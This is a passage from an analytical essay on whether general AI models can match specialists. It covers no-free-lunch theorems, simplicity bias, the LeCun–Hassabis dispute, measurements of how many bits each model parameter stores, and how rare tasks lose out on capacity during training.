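where $\ell$ is the classifier's average loss on those labels, $k$ is its Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ is a small constant. Random guessing has a loss of $\ln C$, so the left-hand side is the classifier's improvement on guessing. The proof works by contradiction. Anyone with a classifier that predicts the labels better than chance could store the labels compactly, by storing the classifier and then only the corrections to its predictions. Random labels have no compact description, so no classifier much smaller than the dataset can do this. With two classes and a billion random labels, a classifier describable in a million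 bits cannot bring its loss more than about 0.0007 below the 0.693 of guessing.

Conversely, if a trained network compresses a dataset's labels, the labels are not random. Goldblum and colleagues trained small networks on a range of tables from a public collection, after balancing the classes so that always predicting the same class would not help. They added up the bits needed for the corrections, the network's compressed parameters and the decoding program, which took about 2.5 kilobytes. On most of the tables, the total was well below the size of the labels written out directly. Image networks also compressed the labels of two standard collections of small photographs.

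The inputs have structure as well. An ordinary file-compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after the researchers shuffled the data. Much of the saving therefore came from the order of the data, so a wasteful file format cannot explain all of it.

#### A vision network on tables

These results show that each dataset has structure, but not that one learner suits them all. To test that, Goldblum and colleagues trained a convolutional network on tables of data on topics such as airline delays and advertisement clicks. Convolutional networks are designed for images and assume that neighboring pixels are related. Here each table column became a pixel, so neighboring pixels had no meaningful relationship, but the network still learned to predict the labels well.

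They explain this by a bound on its error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a network's error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate in training by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of a compressed description of the network. A network that compresses to 1,000 bytes and learns from a million examples will, with 99 percent probability, do at most about 5 percentage points worse on new ones. On the tables, the bound came close to the error they measured. Simplicity alone therefore accounts for most of the network's success, and its assumptions about images did not prevent it. The experiment does not reveal how much better a network designed for tables would have done, which is what a supporter of specialists would want to know.

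#### Language models before training

GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that required longer formulas, and larger versions gave simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did. This tendency might have come from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested an untrained version of its predecessor, GPT-2, with random parameters. They generated a million sequences of ten binary symbols and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. A row of zeros has complexity 1, and alternating zeros and ones have complexity 2. The untrained networks produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and this bias was even stronger in trained networks.

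The architecture therefore has an inductive bias toward simple patterns before it has seen any data. Repetition is a very limited form of simplicity, though, and a network could favor it without favoring the short programs behind chemistry or law. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, does a bounded amount of calculation for each input, so there are many short programs it cannot run.

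#### Choosing among models

Supporters of specialization often take the theorems to mean that an expert must look at each problem and select a suitable learner. Goldblum and colleagues answer that a computer can select one by cross-validation. With enough candidates, one could do well by luck, but they calculate that if 100 million models compete on 20,000 held-back examples, the winner's error on new data will exceed its measured error by less than 3.4 percentage points, with probability above 99 percent. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on the logarithm of that number, as does the penalty for using a mixture. Both methods require training and running every candidate.

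They also combined two image networks, a small one that did better on small datasets and a large one that did better on a large dataset. They added a penalty for relying on the large network. The combination worked well on both the small datasets and the large one, but it needs more memory and computation than either network alone because it contains both.

Wolpert does not accept that cross-validation can be justified without assumptions. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* he objects that bounds like these count errors on all inputs, including those in the training data, and hold the true function fixed while averaging over possible datasets. They therefore support conclusions about unseen inputs only if one assumes something about which functions occur. He concedes that hardly any scientist would give up testing on held-out data, and remarks that nobody has managed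 to write down the assumption that would justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that standard methods can be justified without any claim about the universe. These methods take the data and a set of candidate models that the user supplies, and the theory guarantees only that a method does about as well as the best candidate. The method's breadth therefore depends on the candidates.

### Structure that tasks do not share

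Two tasks can each have plenty of structure and still have none in common. A general learner gains from training on both when a description of the two together is shorter than the two separate descriptions:

$$K(A,B)<K(A)+K(B)$$

The inequality holds by a wide margin if $A$ is French grammar and $B$ is Spanish grammar, but the two sides may be nearly equal if $A$ is a table of chess openings and $B$ is a list of melting points. Goldblum and colleagues compressed each dataset separately, with a network trained for that dataset, so they measured the terms on the right but not the one on the left. Their results support a general *learner*, a method that can learn many tasks by training a new network for each. The argument over specialists concerns a general *model*, which has to store what it needs for all its tasks in one set of parameters.

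It is also not obvious what should count as simple. The length of a program depends on the language, and any preference becomes a preference for short programs in a language designed to suit it. Translating between two languages adds at most the fixed length of a translator, but for small tasks the translator may be longer than the programs. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of preferring low-degree polynomials, which works well if the true function is $f(x)=x$ but very badly if it rounds $x$ down to a multiple of ten, although most people would call both functions simple.

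They ask Goldblum and colleagues what low complexity is relative to. Past success on real datasets does not answer this, they argue, because no-free-lunch reasoning also applies to the step from past tasks to future ones. They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, meaning how briefly a learner can specify something given what it already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a copy on the shelf can specify it with the words "text of Hamlet". Accessibility settles the choice of language by allowing any language the learner already has access to. It guarantees only that no alternative available to the learner would predict much better, not that the predictions will be accurate.

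The choice of datasets matters too. Goldblum and colleagues used product reviews, recorded speech, photographs and published tables, all of which people collected because they expected to learn something from them. People seldom publish a dataset in which nobody can find a pattern. This selection does little harm to the claim that one learner suits the tasks people already care about. But the datasets are weaker evidence about the tasks that would matter if AI went far beyond human ability, because nobody has collected data for those tasks yet.

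Goldfeder and colleagues concede that recent general methods succeed by exploiting structure in a family of tasks, but they add an argument that does not depend on learning. Planning in an arbitrary environment can be computationally intractable in the worst case, and a specialist avoids the worst cases by restricting which environments and goals it handles. This argument supports specialists better than the no-free-lunch theorems do, because computation is a real limit. But the argument concerns worst cases, and a general system also doesn't need to solve environments that never arise.

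### Search is harder than prediction

Structure helps much less when the task is to find something. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter assign higher probability to functions with shorter programs, as Solomonoff induction does. Under this weighting, some search methods beat others once the number of candidates is large enough, but with any method, the expected number of tests needed to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

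Some functions are simple to describe but hard to search, which is an obstacle to arguing that structure makes search easier. In a needle-in-a-haystack function, for example, one candidate out of a million scores 1 and the rest score 0. Describing this function takes a fixed number of bits plus about 20 to give the needle's position, whereas a random function with two possible scores takes about a million. But a test that returns 0 rules out only the candidate tested, so if every position is equally likely, no method does better than testing candidates in random order. Guessing a password is a search of this kind. Prediction is easy on the same function, since a learner that always answers 0 is wrong about only one candidate.

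So a preference for simplicity, which helps a great deal in prediction, does not by itself make a good general searcher. A specialist that knows roughly where the needle lies will find it easily, but so would a general system given the same information. It is also unclear how much the result matters in practice, because the factor of proportionality can be tiny. For a search program 100 bits long, the proof guarantees only that the program will test a share of the candidates on the order of $2^{-100}$, which is far less than one test for any list that could exist. For this reason, Everitt and his coauthors warn against pessimism.

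### General relative to which tasks

Wolpert's later defense of his theorems is compatible with most of this. He writes a method's performance as an average over functions, weighted by how probable each function is, so a method does well if it matches the functions that occur. Anyone who prefers a method therefore has to show that it fits this world, not just that the world isn't uniformly random. He regards results that use Kolmogorov complexity as consistent with his theorems, because they assume a particular weighting of functions and find that some methods do better under it.

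He is right about the logic, and Ebtekar and colleagues agree that every learner needs a bias that does not come from its data. But the point applies equally to specialized models. Someone who believes that a protein model will beat a general one also needs evidence about proteins and the two models, which the theorem does not provide.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies the same idea to the word "general". He defines a system's generality as its average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, within a stated budget of compute, memory, data and time, and argues that the term has no meaning without these. The choice of distribution can determine which of two systems counts as more general. Suppose a general model scores 0.9 on every task, while a specialist scores 1.0 on one task and 0.2 on the rest. The specialist has the higher average only if that one task makes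 up more than 87.5 percent of the work. A hospital department that only reads scans might meet that condition, but a company that sells one assistant to everybody would not.

Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can make a system no longer count as general. This happens when the definition of generality sets a pass mark and the system scores close to it. The system's average score still changes little. If scores lie between 0 and 1, shifting one percent of the weight to tasks on which the system fails completely lowers its average by at most 0.01.

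Hassabis and Elon Musk objected to the view that even people are not general. They argued that brains are general in the same sense as computers, because they can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that a brain with finite resources can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. They are right, but the same is true of every system that could exist, and nearly all the functions left out are patternless ones that nobody could learn or would want to. We can't infer from the fraction of all functions a system can represent what fraction of the *useful* ones it can handle.

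### Why the theorem cannot predict a reversal

When Wolpert published his theorem in the 1990s, narrow programs led in most fields. General models lead now, but the premise that no learner is best at every task has been true throughout. Goldblum and colleagues describe how hand-designed methods for images and for text gave way to neural networks built for each kind of data, and then to transformers that handle all of them. Since the theorem didn't change, it can't explain either the earlier success of specialists or their decline.

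The no-free-lunch theorems also stay the same when systems exceed human ability, so a return to specialization would need another cause that grows stronger as ability rises. For example, the problems that remain once AI has surpassed people might have less in common than those it has already solved, or one model might lack the capacity to learn everything required. Either could be true, but the evidence would have to come from the tasks and the models.

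## What finite memory rules out

The no-free-lunch theorems hold even for learners with unlimited memory. LeCun's separate argument against general intelligence depends on memory being finite. It compares the number of possible tasks with the number a brain could store.

### LeCun's count of functions

About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. If each fiber is either active or inactive at a given moment, the eye can send $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different patterns. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as recognizing a face, is a function that assigns an answer to every pattern. The number of such functions is

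$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

LeCun used the optic nerve example in an interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, but gave the number of functions as $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which is the number of patterns. In December 2025 he gave the larger figure, $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$, and compared it with an upper limit on the number of functions brains could compute. With 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons) and 32 bits to describe each, a complete description of a brain takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. There are at most $2^{3.2\times10^{15}}$ such descriptions, so all possible brains together could compute at most that many functions. The exponent in this limit has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of functions has 301,030.

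The arithmetic is correct, but the same argument applies to any device with finite memory. A memory that can hold any yes-or-no function of $n$ binary inputs needs one bit for each of the $2^n$ input patterns. LeCun's 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits are enough for 51 inputs, so they could store any such function of a black-and-white image seven pixels square, but not of one eight pixels square. Even a memory with one bit for every atom in the Earth, about 10⁵⁰ bits, couldn't store every such function of an image thirteen pixels square. If generality means covering all functions, no physical system is general, and the count can't separate general systems from specialized ones.

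The count also doesn't show that any useful task is out of reach, because almost all of the excluded functions are patternless, and the tasks people want done can be described far more briefly. If each task took a megabyte to describe and shared nothing with any other task, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits would still hold 400 million of them. This doesn't prove that a brain could learn those 400 million tasks, because the count limits only how many functions fit, not which ones.

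LeCun's better example is an optic nerve that is cut and has its fibers reconnected in a random but fixed order. He predicts that even if this happened in infancy, the person would never see as well as others do. Cells in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbors, and signals from neighboring points in the scene would now arrive far apart. The task still has a lot of structure, since it is ordinary vision plus a list of where each fiber went. That list takes about 18 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. If LeCun is right, a brain can fail at a task that has a short description.

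He cites no experiment, and his interviewer thought brains were impressively good at adjusting. Even if the prediction is right, the cause would be the layout of the brain's connections, since the brain would have as much memory as before. Artificial networks don't have to share this weakness. A network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer learns equally well in either order. Goldblum and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on tables, and it learned them even though its connections were local.

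In the AI Podcast interview, LeCun answers the objection about patternless functions by comparing them to heat. A few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, describe what we can know about a gas. The positions and velocities of its molecules hold vastly more information, which physicists call entropy. He suggests that the molecules might be moving in a strongly structured way that people aren't wired to perceive. Some hidden structure of this kind certainly exists. For example, an encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key, although a short program produced it. But structured functions are a vanishingly small share of all functions, whether or not anyone can perceive their structure. Hidden patterns might well include some useful tasks that people miss, but finding them would take evidence about the world, because the number of functions is the same whether or not such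 tasks exist.

### General and universal

The Decoder reported that Hassabis replied to LeCun on X that he was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Goldfeder and colleagues, following earlier work, define a universal intelligence as one that acts well in all computable environments. Hassabis requires only that a general intelligence could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He counts brains and today's large AI models as general because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with a fixed set of rules and an endless tape to write on.

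Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a brain is close to a Turing machine, and argue that finite memory, time and attention would in any case limit it to "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This reply to Hassabis is half successful. He assumes enough memory, which is the resource in dispute, so his argument gives no reason to think that a model of fixed size can do many things well at once. But the reply overlooks part of his comparison, because a Turing machine's tape is separate from its rules, and a small set of rules can use a very long tape. Similarly, a person with a notebook and a library can do work that would never fit in anyone's head.

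The two men also disagreed about chess. LeCun had said that humans "suck" at it because exploring the tree of possible moves takes more speed and memory than a brain has. Hassabis granted that Carlsen, with finite memory and limited time to decide, may not play optimally. He found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could play so well, and could invent chess, science and the 747. Both can be right, because LeCun was judging how well people do at one task, while Hassabis was considering how many kinds of task they can take up.

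In chess, a memory limit does keep people from doing something they care about. They lack a fast, exact *working* memory that could briefly hold thousands of positions without error. Total storage isn't the obstacle, since a program that beats Carlsen fits on a phone and occupies a minute fraction of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. The program would still win if Carlsen had learned nothing but chess, so the example doesn't show that his brain had to give up chess ability to make room for other skills.

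### What breadth costs in program length

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) gives a more exact account of what a broad predictor must contain. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, considers endless sequences of zeros and ones that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It has learned a sequence if it makes no wrong guesses after some point. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, storage and data, and measures the Kolmogorov complexity of each sequence and predictor, which is the length of the shortest program for it.

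For any predictor $p$, one can write down a sequence that defeats it. The first symbol is the opposite of $p$'s first guess, the second is the opposite of what $p$ guesses after seeing the first, and so on. The predictor is then wrong every time. A program for this sequence consists of $p$ itself and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than $p$. Now suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits. The sequence that defeats $p$ can't be among them, so its complexity exceeds $n$, and therefore

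$$K(p)\ \ge\ n-c$$

where $K(p)$ is the complexity of the predictor and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. The argument also works for measures of complexity that include computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no time.

Legg's other results greatly weaken the argument that specialists have an advantage because breadth requires a longer program. He shows that a predictor of about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits is enough to learn every sequence that a program of up to $n$ bits can generate. It runs all these programs side by side and predicts with one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some programs stop producing output, so the predictor must also store how many keep going, and that number takes up nearly all of its length. For $n$ = 1,000,000 the total is 1,000,041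 bits plus a constant. Legg also proves that there are *single* sequences, with complexity only a little above $n$, that no predictor much shorter than $n$ bits can learn. A specialist in one of these sequences can therefore be shorter than a general predictor for all sequences of similar complexity by at most a logarithmic term.

Predictors that specialize in easy sequences can be much shorter than general ones. A short predictor can also learn some very complex sequences, as long as it can pick up the complexity from the data. For example, a block of a million random bits repeated forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a small program that looks for repetition will learn the sequence after reading the block. A predictor therefore needs to start with only what it can't learn by observation.

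The general predictor is impractically slow. For $n$ = 1,000, it may have to run about 10³⁰¹ programs. In Legg's setting, breadth requires little extra memory, and almost all the extra resources it needs are computation. The theorem also requires success on *every* sequence up to the given complexity, including those that never occur in practice.

### Bits per parameter

None of these arguments gives the amount that a trained model actually stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured it using generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program chose every attribute at random except the place of work, which was determined by the employer. Knowing one person's birthday therefore didn't help a model guess another's, and it could give the right answers only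 by storing them. Each person's attributes amount to about 47 bits, excluding the name.

The researchers trained language models of many sizes and shapes on these texts, then calculated the minimum number of bits each model must store to be as accurate as it was. After enough training, the result was about 2 bits per parameter, nearly regardless of the model's depth and width or the type of data. At that rate, 20 million biographies fill a model with roughly half a billion parameters. The models could also answer questions such as when a given person was born, so they had not simply memorized sentences.

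"Enough training" meant about 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different wording. With 100 exposures, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. A fact that is common on the web easily passes 1,000 exposures, but one that appears in only a handful of obscure documents doesn't, so a model can fail to learn a fact even when it has ample capacity to store it.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens instead of English, and measured how many fewer bits it took to write down the strings with the model's help. Storage stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Giving each parameter 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. If synapses are anything like parameters, LeCun's figure of 32 bits per synapse is therefore probably too high. With 2 bits per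 synapse, a brain could store any function of up to 47 inputs, down from 51.

A trillion parameters at these rates would hold the following amounts.

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 450 GB |
| Facts met 1,000 times | 2 | 250 GB |
| Facts met 100 times | 1 | 125 GB |
| Facts met 1,000 times, with parameters later rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 88 GB |

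These totals assume that the rates hold for models hundreds of times larger than the largest one Morris and colleagues trained, which had 1.5 billion parameters. If they do, 250 GB is a lot of room for facts, about 240 bits, or five of the invented biographies, for every person alive. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a trillion parameters could hold about 140 times over. The estimate is loose, since it allows less than 0.7 bits of knowledge for each word. But 250 GB is small for raw data, enough for about 320 human genomes written out in full.

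Two of their other findings affect how tight the limit is. Capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3 in a mixture-of-experts model that used 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, so a developer can add room for facts without adding nearly as much computation to each answer. Junk in the training text, however, tightens the limit. When seven eighths of the text was junk, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge from 100 exposures as they did without the junk. Much of this loss is avoidable. With 1,000 exposures, the factor fell from 20 to 1.3. With 100, adding a special token to the start of each useful text reduced it to 2, because the model learned which texts were worth remembering.

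#### A challenge to the linear rule

At a fixed number of bits per parameter, twice as many facts need twice as many parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that earlier experiments trained too briefly and tuned too little to find the true limit. They trained one-layer models on sets of random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the smallest model that could learn a whole set without error. As the sets grew from 45 facts to 49,920, the width of the smallest model (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width.

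This is still consistent with a limit on storage, because the model also keeps a table with one row of numbers for every person, place or relation it knows about, and in these experiments the table grew with the number of facts. Random facts can't be compressed, so the whole model must contain at least as many bits as the facts do. The same reasoning applies to a theorem, cited by Basareh and colleagues, that about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough to memorize $N$ facts. A million random yes-or-no facts would then fit in roughly a thousand parameters, but each parameter would have to hold about a thousand bits. Better training may well raise storage above 2 bits per parameter, but not above the number of bits in each parameter. That number is 16 in many models, so a trillion such parameters can hold at most 2,000 GB.

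### Why facts add up and skills can overlap

Unrelated facts take up separate memory. If a billion parameters hold two billion bits, a specialist model of that size can use all of them for pharmacology. A general model of the same size that divides its memory equally between pharmacology and three other subjects has 500 million bits for each. Better training cannot remove this trade-off between breadth and depth, because each bit used for one subject is unavailable for the others. But the trade-off matters only once memory is full. If everything worth knowing about drugs took 300 million bits, both models could store all of it, and the specialist would gain nothing from its remaining memory.

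Skills are different because one procedure can serve many tasks. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries and takes about two megabytes. A program that multiplies takes a few hundred bytes and works for longer numbers too. A system that calculates drug doses, mortgage payments and the loads on beams can use that program for all three and needs to store it only once.

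Suppose, to take invented numbers, that each of 100 tasks requires 10 billion bits for abilities they all share, such as grammar, arithmetic and following an argument, and another 100 million bits specific to that task. A specialist in any one task needs 10.1 billion bits. A general model for all 100 needs 20 billion, about twice as much as one specialist and a fiftieth of what 100 separate specialists would use. If instead 100 million bits were shared and 10 billion were specific to each task, the general model would need about a hundred times as much as a specialist. The strength of the memory argument depends on the real proportions, which nobody has measured for medicine, law or chess.

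The experiments show that models reuse what they learn across examples when the data allow it. Morris and colleagues separate what a model retains about particular texts from what it has learned about text in general. A model that can multiply, for example, can answer "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" without having memorized the answer. Models trained on real text first memorized specifics until they reached capacity. With more data than that, they memorized less, relied more on reusable patterns, and predicted new text better. Basareh and colleagues similarly found that a model of a given size could learn more facts when some implied others, either because a relation was symmetric ("A is married to B" implies "B is married to A") or because one fact followed from two others.

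A shortage of memory therefore pushes a model to find what its tasks have in common, which is nearly the opposite of specialization. This pressure must be strong in current models. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could retain on average only about 0.002 bits per token, so nearly all its ability to predict text must come from recurring patterns. Those patterns may not recur across subjects, however. The structure in these experiments was within one body of text or one set of facts, and a model could in principle learn separate patterns for medicine and for law.

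There is also no sharp line between facts and skills. Fluency in Finnish requires tens of thousands of words, most of which don't help with Portuguese. A strong chess player knows many openings as well as how to calculate. The memory needed for skills like these adds up much as it does for facts.

### Looking facts up

A model that can search a database doesn't have to store its contents. Basareh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize Wikidata, the public collection of facts that supports Wikipedia. They think the figure may be too high, because the experiments behind it stopped at 50 to 200 passes through the data, while recall kept improving up to about 1,000. But even at a tenth of that size, the model would use 100 billion parameters to store facts that fit on an ordinary disk.

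With a search tool, the general model in the pharmacology example can consult the same reference works as the specialist, which removes most of the specialist's advantage in stored facts. The tool also lends some support to Hassabis's comparison with a Turing machine, since the parameters act as the rules and the database acts as a tape that can be enlarged without retraining the model. Tools can also replace some skills, as when a model runs a chess program instead of learning to play.

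Lookup helps less when it isn't clear what to look up. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease can search for its symptoms, but may not think to if they look like flu. It is even harder to use search to notice that a result in one field solves a problem in another, because someone first has to suspect a connection. The facts most worth storing in a model's parameters are therefore those it needs constantly or in combination.

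Reading also takes time. If each lookup adds a thousand tokens to a model's input, a problem that draws on ten thousand scattered facts requires ten million tokens of reading. A model that had already learned the facts could start on the problem at once. In such cases, a specialist with the right facts in its parameters would still be faster and cheaper to run than a general model that could eventually find them all.

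## How tasks compete for room inside one model

Training determines how much of a general model's memory each subject gets. The pharmacology example assumed equal shares, but training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all the training data, so capacity goes wherever it lowers that average most. A task that makes up a small share of the data may get very little, even if the same model could have learned it well when trained on it alone.

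Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied how this happens. They start from the power law for loss, in which a model with fewer parameters ends up with a higher loss even with unlimited training text. If the law holds that far, a small model cannot match a sufficiently large one, however long it trains. They conclude that the small model fails to learn rare tasks and complex ones.

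### Which features a model keeps

The analysis begins with a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The model receives 1,024 random numbers and the name of a task, and must produce that task's outputs. Each output depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, called a feature. A feature's strength is the variance of its output, which is also the average squared error from ignoring it. No two tasks share a feature.

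The model has two stages. An encoder, which all tasks share, compresses the 1,024 inputs to a smaller number of values, and this number is the model's width (written $N$ from here on). A separate decoder for each task then reconstructs the outputs from those values. If the encoder keeps a feature, the decoder can reproduce its output exactly. If the encoder drops it, the decoder can only guess the average, and the error equals the feature's strength. Dropping feature $j$ of task $k$ therefore raises the average loss by

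$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the task's frequency (its share of the training examples) and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the feature's strength. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. They prove that the best encoder of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the largest utility, and that blending features together can't do better. The remaining loss on a task is the sum of the strengths of its dropped features.

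How often a task occurs affects which features the model keeps, but it doesn't enter into the loss on that task. A model may drop a feature that helps a lot on a rare task to make room for one that helps a little on a common task. This improves the model's average performance but makes it worse for someone who only needs the rare task.

When Huang and colleagues trained models on 32 such tasks, the losses closely matched these predictions. They also extended some runs from 100,000 training steps to a million, and the same tasks were still left out.

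### An example with two tasks

Suppose one task makes up 95 percent of the training examples and another makes up 5 percent. Each task has infinitely many features, with strengths $1/j^2$ (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on). The common task's features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059, 0.038 and so on, while the rare task's have utilities of 0.05, 0.0125 and so on. A general model of width 5 keeps the five features with the highest utilities, four from the common task and one from the rare task. A specialist of the same width, trained only on the rare task, keeps five of that task's features.

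| Width | Common features kept by the general model | Rare features kept by the general model | General model's loss on the rare task | Specialist's loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.645 | 0.181 | 0.46 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 41 | 9 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 407 | 93 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 5.4 |

As the models grow, the difference between their losses on the rare task shrinks toward zero, but the ratio of the general model's loss to the specialist's rises toward $1+\sqrt{19}$, or about 5.36. At the cut-off, the last common feature and the last rare feature have nearly equal utility, so the general model keeps about $\sqrt{19}$ common features for every rare one. The rare task thus gets about 19 percent of the width, whatever the width is. Since the loss after keeping $n$ features is roughly $1/n$, the general model's loss on that task approaches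 5.36 times the specialist's. Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on what people use the model for.

The general model is slightly worse than a specialist on the common task. At width 50, its loss is 0.024, compared with 0.020 for the specialist. Specializing therefore helps mostly on tasks that are rare in the general model's training data.

A general model of width 26 keeps 21 common features and five rare ones, so it matches the width-5 specialist on the rare task. It is in effect two specialists, of widths 21 and 5, joined together. Keeping them separate would save no memory overall, but someone who needs only the rare task could run the smaller one and save most of the computation.

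Unshared features are the case most favorable to specialists, because each unit of width helps with only one task. If the two tasks shared all their features, the same five would serve both, and the general model would match either specialist. Even partial overlap would help the general model a lot. If the tasks shared only their four strongest features, a general model of width 5 would keep those four and the common task's fifth. Its loss on the rare task would be 0.221, just 0.04 above the specialist's. The example does leave out one kind of harm. A real model might perform the wrong task, but this one can't, because it is told which task to do and each task has its own decoder.

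### How common tasks erase rare ones

The ranking by utility describes the best possible model of a given width. Training has to reach that model through many small updates, most of which come from common tasks, so what the model learns from an example of a rare task has to last until the next one.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single neuron and two tasks. An angle describes what the neuron encodes. At 0 degrees it encodes the common task's feature, and at 90 degrees the rare task's. Each example turns the neuron toward its own task. If a rare example leaves the neuron at a small angle $\theta_0$ and $G$ common examples follow, the angle becomes approximately

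$$\theta_G\approx\theta_0\,e^{-2\eta G}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of a training step. With $\eta=0.01$, a hundred common examples erase 86 percent of the progress on the rare task, and five hundred erase practically all of it. The next rare example then has to start again from almost nothing. If the model has a second neuron, each neuron settles on one task and the rare task survives.

A larger model benefits in another way too, because the size of an update depends on the error that remains. Once a model has learned the common tasks almost completely, further examples of them hardly change it. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined update from common tasks is at most

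$$2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the largest utility among the common tasks' features and $\delta$ is the loss that remains on those tasks, weighted by frequency. In the two-task example, $\delta$ falls from 0.21 at width 5 to 0.023 at width 50, which reduces this upper limit by a factor of three.

Weak updates protect a rare feature permanently only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature in the model. When a model of width 4 has learned only the common task, its weakest feature has a utility of 0.059. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so common examples will push it out whenever the model starts to learn it. At width 5, the weakest common feature has a utility of only 0.038, so the rare feature can take its place.

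To test this account, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied the missed examples all at once, so that the total number stayed the same. Narrow models learned the task briefly after each set of examples but lost it before the next, while wide models retained enough to build on.

### The same pattern in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, using an openly available design called OLMo. The training data was up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two invented tasks. For these tasks, they assigned each of a hundred random tokens a secret number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model is given two of the tokens and has to predict a third that indicates whether the first has the smaller number. In the addition task, it has to predict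 the token for the sum of the two numbers, starting again from 0 after 99. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model couldn't pass by memorizing its training examples.

Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. With ten to a hundred comparison examples in each batch of about four million tokens, size mostly affected how quickly a model learned. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, while the larger ones reached lower losses. The larger models also did better on this rare task with the same training compute.

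Measurements of the updates fit the explanation. Huang and colleagues measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In a model with 20 million parameters, the alignment averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with a billion parameters, it averaged below 0.0001, so ordinary text barely disturbed what the model had learned about the task.

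These experiments support the mechanism, but they compare small general models only with large ones. Measuring what a model loses by being general would require comparing it directly with a trained specialist of the same size. The invented tasks also had little in common with the surrounding text. A rare task that resembled something common, such as translating a minor dialect of a major language, would probably need far fewer examples.

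#### A cut-off for facts

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar cut-off for facts in models trained on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Models with 70 million parameters remembered almost nothing from the biographies when these made up a quarter of the text or less, but began to remember them once the share passed 30 percent. Longer training hardly helped. At a 20 percent share, recall was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

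Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned such facts from fewer exposures, but they were trained only on biographies. A model may therefore fail to learn a fact even after many exposures, because its capacity may be better used for other material in the training data.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A bit of capacity spent on a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to the fact's frequency. A bit spent on web text lowers it by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. Facts get room once they offer the better return, which happens when their frequency exceeds a threshold

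$$f_{\text{thres}}\propto\frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where $M$ is the model's capacity and $\alpha$ is the exponent with which loss on web text falls as models grow. From their measured $\alpha$, Gu and colleagues predicted that the threshold would fall with the 1.28th power of model size, and they found a power of about 1.15. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. They also tested three families of released models on questions drawn from Wikidata. Larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, although the rate of improvement differed between families.

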